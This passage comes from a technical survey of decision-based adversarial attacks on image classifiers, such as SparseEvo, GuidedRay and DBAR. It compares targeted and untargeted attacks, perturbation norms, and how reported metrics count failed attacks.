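| Attack and query budget | Pointwise | SparseEvo | PGD₀ (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 5,000 | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Targeted, 10,000 | 99.97% | 5.11% | 0.61% |
| Targeted, 20,000 | 99.75% | 0.76% | 0.61% |

For a picture of 50,176 pixels, 0.08% is about 40 pixels and 0.76% about 380. PGD₀ uses gradients and has no query budget.

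Pointwise did badly on targeted attacks largely because it restores only one colour value per query; where the boundary lies had little to do with it. With 20,000 queries, it can restore at most 13.3% of the 150,528 values, and a pixel counts as restored only when all three of its values are back. If the restored values are random, $0.133^3$, or 0.24%, of pixels are restored, which leaves 99.76% changed. The measured median was 99.75%. Vo and colleagues also tried restoring several values per query, and the best version changed a mean of 35% of pixels, compared with 1% for SparseEvo.

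The SparseEvo paper also tested whether a good L2 attack could be adapted to change only a few pixels. After each round of HopSkipJump, a binary search restored as many pixels as possible to their original values. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 20,000 queries, this left 94% of pixels changed on average, compared with 2.5% for SparseEvo, because each new round of an L2 attack changes the whole image again, including the restored pixels. The test may exaggerate the difference, however. According to the paper, the pixels kept in their altered state were those that had changed least, so the procedure would restore the most heavily altered pixels first, and those may be the ones responsible for the wrong label.

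### A successor to SparseEvo

*RLGPA* describes a 2026 attack that also starts from a successful adversarial example and restores original values. It divides the changed values into groups, each usually 0.2% of those remaining, and tests one group per query. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning picks the group size and the order in which groups are tested. The reward is mainly the share of attempted values that are restored, with bonuses for progress late in the search or after a stall. In a separate test, a plain reward of values restored per query worked about as well.

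Its baseline results for SparseEvo differ from those of Vo and colleagues, so the table gives both:

| Median share changed | SparseEvo, from Vo and colleagues | SparseEvo, from *RLGPA* | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, 500 queries | 0.49% | 2.15% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, 1,000 | 3.11% | 2.10% | 8.69% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, 2,000 | 2.51% | 1.81% | 0.85% |
| ImageNet, untargeted, 5,000 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.04% |
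| ImageNet, targeted, 10,000 | 5.11% | 2.75% | 1.16% |
| ImageNet, targeted, 20,000 | 0.76% | 0.70% | 0.34% |

RLGPA did better than SparseEvo in five of the six settings, but SparseEvo did much better on targeted CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries. RLGPA's untargeted gains are about eightfold and sixfold over the paper's own baseline, but only about twofold over the original SparseEvo figures. The second comparison is also rough, because the images were different and RLGPA counts colour values while SparseEvo counts pixels.

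One of its tests shows that the size of a change poorly predicts how much the change matters in L0. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, trying to restore the smallest changes first left a median of 173 of the 3,072 values changed. Starting with the groups with the largest average change left 301, although restoring large changes reduces L2 the most. Starting with groups whose values had the best record in earlier restorations left 28. The rules also form their groups differently, so order isn't the only difference between them. The trained network reached 24.5, not significantly better than the 25.5 from a fixed rule that used this record with one group size.

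Label-only attacks that change just a few pixels also exist for other tasks. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) mentions one against semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel.

### A limit built into the perturbation

RIBA, the score-based attack by Krone and colleagues, needs no size term in its reward because it builds the L∞ limit into the perturbation. The policy produces a list of unrestricted numbers $u$, and the attacker submits

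$$\operatorname{clip}\big(x+\varepsilon\tanh u,\ 0,\ 1\big).$$

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. With $\varepsilon=8/255$, a policy output of 0.5 changes the value by 0.0145, an output of 2 by 0.0302, and an output of 10 by just under 0.0314. Clipping to the valid range can only bring a value closer to the original, so it can't break the limit.

This works one value at a time because an L∞ limit applies to each value separately. In L2, the room left for one value depends on the changes to all the others. Krone and colleagues suggested a penalty for that case and left it untested, but the attacker could instead squash the length of the whole list:

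$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\tanh\big(\|u\|_2\big)\,\frac{u}{\|u\|_2}.$$

This keeps the direction of $u$ and always has an L2 size below $\varepsilon$. Under L0, the attacker can choose a fixed number of pixels.

With a built-in limit on perturbation size, the attacker has no reason to go below the limit. When an attack fails, the attacker also doesn't learn what size would have worked. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 pictures at a limit of 8/255, the same number as the white-box attack PGD. This result doesn't show whether the other 82 needed slightly larger perturbations or much larger ones.

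The squashing step doesn't use scores, so a decision-based attacker could adopt it. But with only labels, finding a first success inside the limit could be practically impossible. Suppose the boundary is flat and 0.2 away in L2 distance, and the attacker changes every CIFAR-10 value by plus or minus 8/255 at random. The typical movement towards or away from the boundary is only 0.031, so the chance of crossing it is about one in ten billion. If all values matter equally, choosing the right signs would move the image 1.74 towards the boundary, so successes exist well inside the limit, but random draws would almost never find one. A penalty or a ratio lets the attacker start with much larger perturbations, succeed often and then shrink them. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues does much the same without a λ, by shrinking the L∞ limit.

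### What the norms miss

None of these measures matches what a person sees. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.03 makes the whole picture slightly lighter. Raising a random half of the values by 0.03 and lowering the rest by 0.03 adds grain, although both changes have the same size in L∞, L2 and L1. If a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1, the largest perturbation possible in every norm, but a person would hardly notice.

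A change is easier to see against a plain sky than in grass. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* accounts for this in a score-based attack, which has three versions according to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks. One minimises only the number of changed pixels, and another also caps the change to each pixel. In the third, the cap depends on how much nearby colours vary, so the attacker can make larger changes in textured areas.

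Perceptual measures replace the norm altogether. The structural similarity index, for example, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two pictures. The general formulation of decision-based attacks by Zheng and colleagues does not fix a distance measure, so a perceptual one could replace $\rho$, and the strict condition would still rank successes correctly. The search steps would need more work, because the Boundary Attack's sideways step keeps the L2 distance constant but could make the perturbation much more visible.

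## Attacks that need one particular wrong label

A targeted attacker chooses a label $t$ in advance and counts an attempt as a success only if the model returns that label:

$$s_t(\delta)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } C(x+\delta)=t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad t\neq y .$$

Suppose the picture shows a tiger cat and the attacker wants the label "dalmatian". A perturbation that makes the model return "bus" would succeed in an untargeted attack but fails in this one. The attacker sees the label "bus", but $s_t$ gives it the same value as "tiger cat". The formulas for the objectives need no other change, but the search becomes much harder.

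### The nearest wrong label

Write $\rho^*_t$ for the size of the smallest perturbation that produces label $t$, and $\rho^*$ for the size of the smallest one that produces any wrong label. Then

$$\rho^*=\min_{t\neq y}\ \rho^*_t .$$

A perturbation changes the label exactly when it produces one of the wrong labels, so the set of untargeted successes is the union of the sets of targeted successes, one for each wrong label. The smallest perturbation size for an untargeted attack is therefore the smallest of the minimum sizes for each wrong label.

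A targeted attack never needs a smaller perturbation than an untargeted one. Suppose changing an image's label to "bus" takes a perturbation of 0.03, changing it to "dalmatian" takes 0.08, and every other wrong label takes more. An untargeted attack needs 0.03, but a targeted attack needs more unless its target is "bus". ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a wrong label chosen at random has a 1 in 999 chance of being the one that needs the smallest perturbation.

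The white-box attack DeepFool relies on this relation. According to Brendel and colleagues, it estimates the distance to every other class by treating the classifier as linear, then steps towards the nearest one.

The same paper shows how large the difference can be in practice. These ratios come from its median squared perturbations, after taking square roots:

| Targeted length divided by untargeted length | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (VGG-19) |
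|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.3 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The number of classes probably explains part of the increase, since the nearest of 999 wrong labels is likely to be much closer than a typical one. It can't explain the whole increase, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes.

The smallest perturbation that causes one particular wrong label is at least as large as the smallest that causes any wrong label, but a targeted attack can still find a smaller perturbation than an untargeted one if the search stops early. On MNIST with 1,000 queries, Chen and colleagues measured a median L2 size of 5.41 for the targeted Boundary Attack and 6.14 for the untargeted one. The medians for OPT were 4.84 targeted and 6.79 untargeted. This is probably because the targeted attacks started from a real digit, while the untargeted ones started from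 the original image blended with random noise. By 20,000 queries, the untargeted versions of both attacks had the smaller perturbations.

Results also depend on how experimenters choose the target label. Chen and colleagues pick it at random, while Ma and colleagues take the next label in the dataset's numbered list. ImageNet's list often places related classes side by side (Persian cat follows tiger cat), so the next label is probably an easier target than a random one.

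### What the condition does to each objective

In a targeted attack, the strict condition gives an infinite loss to every label except the target. An untargeted attacker can start from random pixels, but a targeted attacker would have to keep generating random images until the model classified one as the target, such as "dalmatian".

The boundary distance is infinite in far more directions for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one. Ma and colleagues point out that an untargeted attacker can escape the correct label by moving far enough in any direction, whereas a direction that leads to the target class is hard to find. The target region may also occupy only a short stretch of the ray. Suppose the target is "dalmatian" and the label along a ray is "tiger cat" up to a distance of 0.3, "bus" up to 0.5, "dalmatian" up to 0.6, and "bus" again beyond that. The boundary distance is 0.3 for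 an untargeted attack and 0.5 for the targeted one. A query at 0.7 returns "bus", so the targeted attacker may discard a direction that works. One-query comparisons like those in Sign-OPT are therefore less reliable in targeted attacks.

Under the weighted sum, the attacker gives up at a smaller λ when the target label needs a larger perturbation. The ideal policy is to attack only if the smallest successful perturbation is below $1/\lambda$, so aiming for "bus" is worthwhile up to $\lambda=33$, but aiming for "dalmatian" only up to 12.5. At $\lambda=20$, the smallest successful perturbations score 0.4 for "bus" and −0.6 for "dalmatian".

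The effect is stronger for a policy that reaches the target by luck. If only one in ten label-changing perturbations produces the target, all the success probabilities on the invented curve used earlier fall to a tenth. The value of $\lambda$ at which leaving the picture unchanged becomes the best choice also falls to a tenth, from 17.6 to 1.76. At $\lambda=5$, where the untargeted attacker could score 0.683, the targeted attacker can't do better than leaving the picture unchanged.

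The ratio reward is $1/\rho$ for a success and $-1/\rho$ for a failure. Huang and colleagues note in a footnote that replacing the condition in this reward with "the label equals the target" makes DBAR a targeted attack. All their image experiments are untargeted, so they never tested this version.

Suppose that the targeted success probability $p$ never exceeds 10% at any size. If all of a policy's perturbations have the same size $\rho$, the mean reward satisfies

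$$R(\rho)=\frac{2p-1}{\rho}\ \le\ \frac{2\times0.1-1}{\rho}=-\frac{0.8}{\rho}.$$

This upper limit is −16 at a size of 0.05 and −1.6 at 0.5, and it keeps rising towards zero as the perturbation grows. A policy that always fails has a mean reward of $-1/\rho$, so a perturbation more than 25% larger than another scores higher even if it never succeeds:

$$-\frac{1}{\rho'}>-\frac{0.8}{\rho}\quad\text{whenever}\quad \rho'>1.25\,\rho .$$

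For instance, hitting the target 10% of the time at a size of 0.05 scores −16, while never hitting it at 0.07 scores −14.3. No size is best, but if pixel limits cap the L∞ size at 1, the best size is between 0.8 and 1, where little of the original picture is left.

Enlarging a failed perturbation usually helps an untargeted attack, because large enough noise changes almost any label, but in a targeted attack it may only produce a wrong label that isn't the target.

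A policy that hasn't yet learned anything about the target also normally has a success rate of 10% or less. The probabilities of all the labels add up to 1, so at most nine labels can each have a probability above 10%. On ImageNet, that leaves at least 990 of the 999 wrong labels at or below 10%.

The optimum is missing because DBAR starts its search with random noise centred on the original picture. A policy centred on a photograph of a dalmatian, with only a little noise, would succeed almost every time, and its positive reward would favour smaller perturbations. An attacker could set DBAR's starting mean to the difference between such a photograph and the original, though Huang and colleagues report no test of this.

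### Starting from a picture of the target class

Other decision-based attacks already start this way. Brendel and colleagues begin a targeted Boundary Attack with a picture that the model correctly assigns to the target class. This picture already meets the condition $s_t=1$, but the perturbation replaces one photograph with another. The attack then shrinks the perturbation while keeping the target label. Their example starts from a dalmatian and moves towards a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people clearly see a cat with no trace of the dog, but the network still returns "dalmatian".

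A picture $x_t$ of the target class also gives a direction-based attack a finite starting value. The ray from $x$ through $x_t$ reaches the target class no later than $x_t$, so the boundary distance along it is at most $\|x_t-x\|$. ARS-OPT, the attack in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, takes its first direction from such a picture.

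The remedy guarantees a success but leaves the attacker very far from the original. Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump with both goals:

| Median L2 size after | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100, untargeted | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100, targeted | 6.12 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
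| ImageNet, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

They give two reasons for the gap. The targeted problem is harder in itself, and an arbitrary picture of the target class may lead the search into a bad local minimum. They left the choice of better starting pictures to later work. (One sentence in their description of the algorithm swaps the targeted and untargeted starts, but the experimental section has them the right way round.)

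The Tangent Attack of Ma and colleagues finds smaller perturbations by changing HopSkipJump's jump. It draws a hemisphere around the current boundary point and moves to the place where a line from the original picture just touches the hemisphere. On Inception-v3 with 10,000 queries, this reduced the mean L2 size of the perturbation from 30.4 to 25.6 in targeted attacks, but only from 7.97 to 7.79 in untargeted ones.

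Ma and colleagues also built a version with an ellipsoid for curved boundaries, and report that the hemisphere suits targeted attacks better. They say this is because the target region is "narrower and more scattered", which makes the boundary smoother. That seems backwards, since a narrow region would normally have a more curved boundary. The evidence is also weak, because the two versions differed by only 0.02 in that targeted test.

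Substitute models help less reliably in targeted attacks. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization* compares Sign-OPT with Prior-OPT, which adds gradients from substitutes. With two substitutes for Inception-v4, Prior-OPT reached a mean perturbation size of 3.1 in untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries, while Sign-OPT reached 8.8. In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT's mean was smaller than Sign-OPT's at 10,000 queries (21.4 against 27.5) but larger at 20,000 (18.0 against 16.3).

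A likely reason appears in the paper that introduced Prior-OPT, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025). A ray that reaches the dalmatian region in the target model may not reach it in the substitute. The attack therefore checks the substitute's label slightly farther along the ray and, if that label is wrong, uses it as a temporary target for calculating the gradient. Otherwise, it searches the ray for the first wrong label and uses that. The temporary target may not be dalmatian, so the gradient may carry little information about how to reach the dalmatian region.

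A target-class picture needs extra preparation when the attack doesn't search among pixels directly. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) searches among the codes of a generative model, where an encoder $E$ turns a picture into a code $z$ and a generator $G$ turns a code back into a picture. The generator doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so the attack adds the missing detail, $R=x-G(z)$, to every picture it generates. Adding the tiger cat's missing detail to a generated dalmatian would distort the dalmatian. The attack therefore subtracts $R$ from the target picture before encoding it:

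$$z_t=E\big(\operatorname{clip}(x_t-R,\,0,\,1)\big).$$

Adding $R$ back later gives something close to $x_t$. If the result still has the wrong label, up to 50 steps of gradient descent adjust the code. These steps need gradients from some classifier, and a label-only target model doesn't provide them.

### Finding a direction that reaches the target

A target-class picture solves the starting problem only if the attack can use the whole difference between the two pictures. RayS can't, because it searches only directions whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. If a dalmatian picture differs from the original by $(0.30,\,-0.02,\,0.50)$ in three values, RayS can keep only the signs, $(+1,\,-1,\,+1)$. A ray from the original in that direction misses the dalmatian picture and may never reach the target class.

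With GuidedRay, Yuan and colleagues try to find sign directions that do. They first measured how often one picture supplies such a direction. For each of 5,000 correctly classified pictures per dataset, they chose a random target, took the signs of the difference between the original and another picture, and tested 200 distances along the ray. The ray reached the target in this share of cases:

| Source of the direction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
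|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the target class | 38.7% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Picture of another class | 21.5% | 3.6% | 0.5% |

A target-class picture helps most when there are many classes. On ImageNet it raises the success rate almost twentyfold, but still fails about nine times in ten. The second row also fits the earlier point about larger noise, since ordinary rays do reach wrong labels but seldom the one the attacker wants. Multiplying each rate by the number of wrong labels suggests that an ordinary ray passes through roughly two wrong labels on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 and five on ImageNet.

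One direction often fails, so the attacker has to try several different ones. Yuan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by generating sets of directions from target-class pictures and grouping the sets by how far their directions departed from the first one. In the least varied group, 38% of the directions worked, but only 73% of the sets contained a working direction. If the directions had succeeded independently at that rate, nearly every set would have contained one. In the most varied group, 40% of the directions worked and 98% of the sets contained at least one that did. Variety barely raised the success rate of individual directions, but it made them less likely to fail together.

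GuidedRay turns this into a search with the following steps:

1. The attacker takes a reference picture, meaning one that the model assigns to the target class, and changes it at random by adding noise, rotating it, cropping and enlarging it, or altering its colours.
2. The attacker computes the signs of the difference between the changed reference and the original.
3. The attacker sends one query along that direction, at the same L2 distance from the original as the changed reference. If the two pictures differ by a root-mean-square amount of 0.35 per value, the query changes every value by 0.35.
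4. If the label is the target, the attacker finds the boundary distance by binary search and then improves the direction with RayS's block flips. Otherwise the attacker discards the direction and returns to step 1.

Step 3, which the paper calls the Fast Test, saves queries but can reject a direction that would have worked at another distance. With unchanged references, the test reportedly accepted 42.7% of directions on CIFAR-10, 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 47.2% on ImageNet. These rates are puzzling because testing one distance should not succeed more often than scanning 200 distances along the same kind of ray, and the scan reached the target in only 10.1% of cases on ImageNet. The Fast Test's ImageNet rate also exceeds the 42.0% of ImageNet attacks with one reference that found any direction within 10,000 queries. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The scan clipped pixel values to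 the valid range, while the formula for the Fast Test shows no clipping, so the two procedures may have tested different pictures.

The main comparison used 1,000 pictures per dataset, with an L∞ limit of 0.03 for the two CIFAR sets and 0.2 for ImageNet. Every attack except RayS received the same single reference. Success rates within 5,000 queries were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
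|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| RayS | 38.9% | 3.0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% |
| Bounce (2024) | 69.5% | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |

GuidedRay also led at 500, 1,000 and 3,000 queries on all three datasets. But its advantage over HopSkipJump on ImageNet is modest, and the limit of 0.2 lets the attacker change every value by a fifth of its full range. In the paper's untargeted ImageNet tests, GuidedRay succeeded on 93.9% of pictures with a limit of 0.03, and RayS on 93.4%. The new way of finding directions therefore matters much less when any wrong label counts as a success.

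RayS failed on ImageNet because it never found a direction that reached the target, even with 10,000 queries. Giving it a reference isn't enough to fix this. When Yuan and colleagues started RayS on CIFAR-100 from the signs of one target-class difference, it improved only modestly and stayed well behind GuidedRay. The later search also matters, since replacing GuidedRay's ordered block flips with random ones lowered its success rate from 81.0% to 69.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.4% to 23.2% on CIFAR-100.

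More reference pictures helped considerably:

| GuidedRay, success within 5,000 queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reference | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |
| 3 references | 89.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% |
| 10 references | 91.1% | 42.8% | 71.4% |
| 30 references | not reported | not reported | 77.4% |
| 50 references | not reported | 49.1% | not reported |

The gain on ImageNet comes mainly from finding a direction at all. In separate tests with up to 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found a direction for 42.0% of pictures with one reference and 75.1% with ten. These shares are close to the success rates in the table, so once the attack had a direction, it usually got the perturbation under 0.2. On CIFAR-100, where the limit was a stricter 0.03, 61.3% of attacks with ten references found a direction but only 42.8% met the limit. The other attacks always had only one reference,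 so these results don't show how GuidedRay would compare with them if they could also choose among several.

The last test used two CIFAR-10 networks hardened against attack, one trained on adversarial examples and the other with TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on ordinary pictures against resistance to perturbations. Within 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of pictures against each network, while Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump, Bounce and the Tangent Attack succeeded on at most 1.3%. GuidedRay still did far worse than against the ordinary network, where it had succeeded on 81.0%. The comparison did not include RayS, which uses the same search method as GuidedRay and had beaten HopSkipJump on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at both 500 and 1,000 queries.

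## How failures and sizes are counted in reported results

Researchers often score an attack by a quantity it doesn't optimise. The Boundary Attack shrinks an L2 distance for as long as it runs, but Shukla and colleagues scored it by whether that distance fell below a limit. DBAR trains on success divided by perturbation size, but Huang and colleagues compare it with other attacks by success rate alone. The choice of measure can determine which attack looks better, mostly because of how failures are counted.

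| Measure | What it computes | How a failed image counts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at $K$ queries | share of images with a success inside the size limit | as zero, however close the attack came |
| Median or mean size at $K$ queries | size of the smallest success so far on each image | by its size, if the attack has any success at all |
| Mean queries over successes | average queries needed on the images where the attack met the limit | not at all |
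| Area under the success curve | success rate averaged over every query count from 0 to $K$ | as zero throughout |

For the second measure, the choice of horizontal axis matters. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer point out in *SurFree* that earlier papers plotted perturbation size against the number of iterations. This hides the pauses in HopSkipJump's progress, when the attacker is probing for the next direction and the perturbation doesn't shrink. A plot against queries shows these pauses as plateaus.

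### Two attacks on ten images

Suppose attacks A and B each get 1,000 queries per image, and a success counts if its size is at most 0.05. These numbers are invented:

| Image | A, final size | A, queries to reach 0.05 | B, final size | B, queries to reach 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 100 | 0.032 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 120 | 0.034 | 250 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 150 | 0.035 | 300 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 200 | 0.037 | 350 |
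| 5 | 0.020 | 250 | 0.038 | 400 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 380 | 0.040 | 450 |
| 7 | 0.12 | never | 0.041 | 500 |
| 8 | 0.15 | never | 0.044 | 550 |
| 9 | 0.18 | never | 0.048 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.25 | never | 0.060 | never |

Attack A does very well on six images and badly on four, while B does moderately well on nearly all of them.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, limit 0.05 | 60% | 90% | B |
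| Success rate, limit 0.03 | 60% | 0% | A |
| Median size | 0.022 | 0.039 | A |
| Mean size | 0.080 | 0.041 | B |
| Mean queries over successes | 200 | 400 | A |
| Area under the success curve | 0.48 | 0.54 | B |

Making A's four failures worse would raise its mean but not its median. If A were a fixed-budget attack, those four runs would end with no adversarial example and so no size. Counting the missing sizes as infinite would leave the median at 0.022 but make the mean infinite. Leaving the four images out would give A a mean of 0.017, less than half of B's.

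The average over successes also depends on when the experimenter stops. With a budget of 400 queries, B's average would fall from 400 to 300 queries, even though the attack would be unchanged and four of its nine successes would be lost.

Real attacks swap places in the same way. Maho and colleagues tested four of them on 350 ImageNet pictures, giving all four the same first adversarial example so that none had an easier start. SurFree, their own attack from 2021, tries random directions without estimating gradients. GeoDA and QEBA both estimate gradients from low-frequency probes. The success rates after 1,000 queries were:

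| L2 limit | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 88% | 93% | 88% | 96% |
| 10 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
| 5 | 9% | 21% | 30% | 31% |

GeoDA beats QEBA at the two looser limits but loses at the strictest one. The ranking also depends on the query budget. SurFree led at every limit up to 2,000 queries, but by 10,000 QEBA had the smallest mean perturbation (2.09, against 2.72 for SurFree and 4.63 for GeoDA). A version of HopSkipJump (3.48) had also overtaken GeoDA by then.

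### Averages that leave out the failures

An average taken only over successful attacks can mislead, as the targeted CIFAR-10 tests by Yuan and colleagues show. Within 5,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 389 of the 1,000 images, and GuidedRay, which searches for directions that reach the target class, succeeded on 810. Their average query counts were nearly equal, at 1,664 for RayS and 1,628 for GuidedRay, but these averages cover different sets of images, and GuidedRay's set probably includes many harder ones.

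The published success rates allow a rough correction. GuidedRay had 144 successes by 500 queries, 313 by 1,000 and 695 by 3,000. Its fastest 389 successes therefore took at most

$$\frac{144\times500+169\times1{,}000+76\times3{,}000}{389}\approx1{,}206$$

queries on average, well below the 1,664 for RayS. The other 421 successes, which RayS has no counterpart for, pulled GuidedRay's average up. (The fastest 389 need not be the same images that RayS solved, so this isn't an exact comparison.)

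On CIFAR-100, the average query counts are even closer. RayS averages 2,288 queries with a success rate of 3.0%, and GuidedRay averages 2,287 with a success rate of 30.4%. The RayS average is based on 30 images. Yuan and colleagues print the averages next to the success rates for this reason, but their text still describes GuidedRay's query use as only slightly lower, which understates the advantage of their attack.

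The area under the success curve avoids the problem. Let $q_i$ be the number of queries after which the attack first met the limit on image $i$, and $N$ the number of images. Each success raises the curve by $1/N$ from $q_i$ onwards, so

$$\frac1K\int_0^K S(q)\,dq=\frac1N\sum_{\text{successes}}\Big(1-\frac{q_i}{K}\Big)=S(K)\Big(1-\frac{\bar q}{K}\Big),$$

where $S(q)$ is the success rate after $q$ queries and $\bar q$ is the mean over successes. A success contributes the share of the budget it left unused, and a failure contributes nothing. Counting every failure as $K$ queries and averaging over all images gives $K$ times one minus this area, so the two measures always rank attacks in the same order.

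The formula reproduces the published areas for GuidedRay and Bounce, and supplies the others:

| CIFAR-10, targeted, 5,000 queries | Mean over successes | Success rate | Area | Mean with failures counted as 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 2,556 | 51.8% | 0.253 | 3,734 |
| Bounce | 2,568 | 69.5% | 0.338 | 3,310 |
| RayS | 1,664 | 38.9% | 0.260 | 3,702 |
| GuidedRay | 1,628 | 81.0% | 0.546 | 2,269 |

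Counting failures increases GuidedRay's advantage over RayS from 2% to 39%. But the area is biased toward early successes, so RayS comes out slightly ahead of HopSkipJump despite solving 129 fewer images. An attacker willing to use 5,000 queries per image would prefer HopSkipJump.

Yuan and colleagues also report how many queries each attack needs to reach a chosen success rate. Among the older attacks on CIFAR-10, RayS needed the fewest queries to reach 20% (1,329), but Bounce needed the fewest to reach 30% (2,133).

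Averaging queries over successful attacks only can make a defence look useless. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng and colleagues average queries this way and report that attacks on adversarially trained networks took about as many queries as attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, even though success rates fell significantly.

To compare how hard different networks are to attack, Zheng and colleagues divide the mean number of queries over successful runs by the success rate. This ratio rises as more runs fail, but it understates the queries used per success because it leaves out those used in failed runs. For RayS on CIFAR-10, the ratio is 4,277. If every failed run used its whole query budget, RayS used about 9,500 queries per success, compared with 2,800 for GuidedRay.

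### DBAR's comparison with older attacks

Huang and colleagues compared the single-image version of DBAR with the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified test images from each of four datasets, with at most 20,000 queries per image, and counted any wrong label within an L∞ size of 0.04 as a success. Against ResNet20, all three attacks reached 100% on CIFAR-10 and STL10, so those tests can't separate them. The VGG11 network was harder to attack:

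| Success rate against VGG11 | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | DBAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71% | 78% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63% | 80% | 84% |
| STL10 | 59% | 90% | 78% |
| Caltech101 | 51% | 80% | 82% |

DBAR leads on three of the four datasets. Its lead over HopSkipJump on Caltech101 is about the size of the sampling error for 1,000 images, and the largest gap between the two attacks is on STL10, where HopSkipJump leads. The paper gives no query counts or perturbation sizes for these runs, so a Boundary Attack run that ended at 0.041 counts the same as one that ended at 0.4. The results therefore don't show whether DBAR achieved a better balance of success and size, which was the purpose of its reward.

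The choice of norm may also have affected the results. Huang and colleagues ran both older attacks with the default settings of Foolbox, a Python library, but don't state which norm the attacks minimise under those settings. If both minimised L2, as the original Boundary Attack does, the comparison favoured DBAR because it trained on the norm used for scoring.

In the four-pixel example with unequal weights, an attack that solved the L2 problem perfectly would count as a failure under an L∞ limit of 0.12, even though a successful perturbation of L∞ size 0.1 exists.

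On a CIFAR-10 picture, a perturbation that resembles random noise stays within an L∞ limit of 0.04 only up to an L2 size of about 0.6, whereas an L∞ attack can change every value by 0.04, for an L2 size of 2.2. This difference would matter only for hard pictures, which determine whether an attack scores 78% or 84%. On easier pictures, HopSkipJump's perturbations would usually fit inside the limit, since their median L2 size on CIFAR-10 was 0.13 after 20,000 queries in the tests by Chen and colleagues. A mismatch in norms can't explain the STL10 result, where DBAR lost. Running the L∞ version of HopSkipJump would show how much of DBAR's lead on the other datasets comes from the norm.

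Huang and colleagues also attacked a network that classifies time series, comparing DBAR with two white-box attacks, the fast gradient sign method and BIM, which repeats that method in small steps. DBAR had the highest success rate on six of ten datasets, tied on one and lost on three. They removed DBAR's query limit for this test, while the fast gradient sign method takes a single step, so success rates alone are weak evidence of which attack is more efficient.

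### Whether the perturbations transfer

The paper's second claim is that DBAR's perturbations work better on networks they weren't made for. Huang and colleagues took the perturbations from the CIFAR tests and applied each to the other network:

| Made on, then tested on | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | DBAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 then VGG11 | 4% | 4% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 then ResNet20 | 10% | 10% | 36% |
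| CIFAR-100, ResNet20 then VGG11 | 14% | 14% | 24% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 then ResNet20 | 14% | 9% | 45% |

These gaps are much larger than those in the main test, and they don't come from DBAR having more successes to transfer. If the CIFAR-10 rates in the second row include images on which the original attack failed, dividing them by the success rates on VGG11 to correct for this still gives 14% for the Boundary Attack, 13% for HopSkipJump and 43% for DBAR.

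Huang and colleagues suggest that perturbations from gradient-estimating attacks transfer poorly because they are too specific to one network and one picture, but their size could be the reason instead. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump keep shrinking a perturbation until it only just crosses the first network's boundary, so a slightly different boundary in the second network is enough to undo it. DBAR has to keep most of its random draws successful, so its perturbations probably go further past the boundary. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks built on substitute models succeeded more often as the size limit rose, for every method they tested. This table doesn't give the sizes of the perturbations, so we can't tell whether DBAR finds better directions or merely makes larger changes. Scaling all the perturbations to the same L∞ size before transferring them would answer that.

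### Tests under common conditions

BlackboxBench removes some of these differences by running 13 decision-based attacks in one codebase with the same limits. Untargeted attacks get 10,000 queries and targeted ones get 100,000. An attack succeeds only if its perturbation measures at most 0.03 in the L∞ norm or 3 in the L2 norm. Most of the attacks run in both norms, including some designed for only one.

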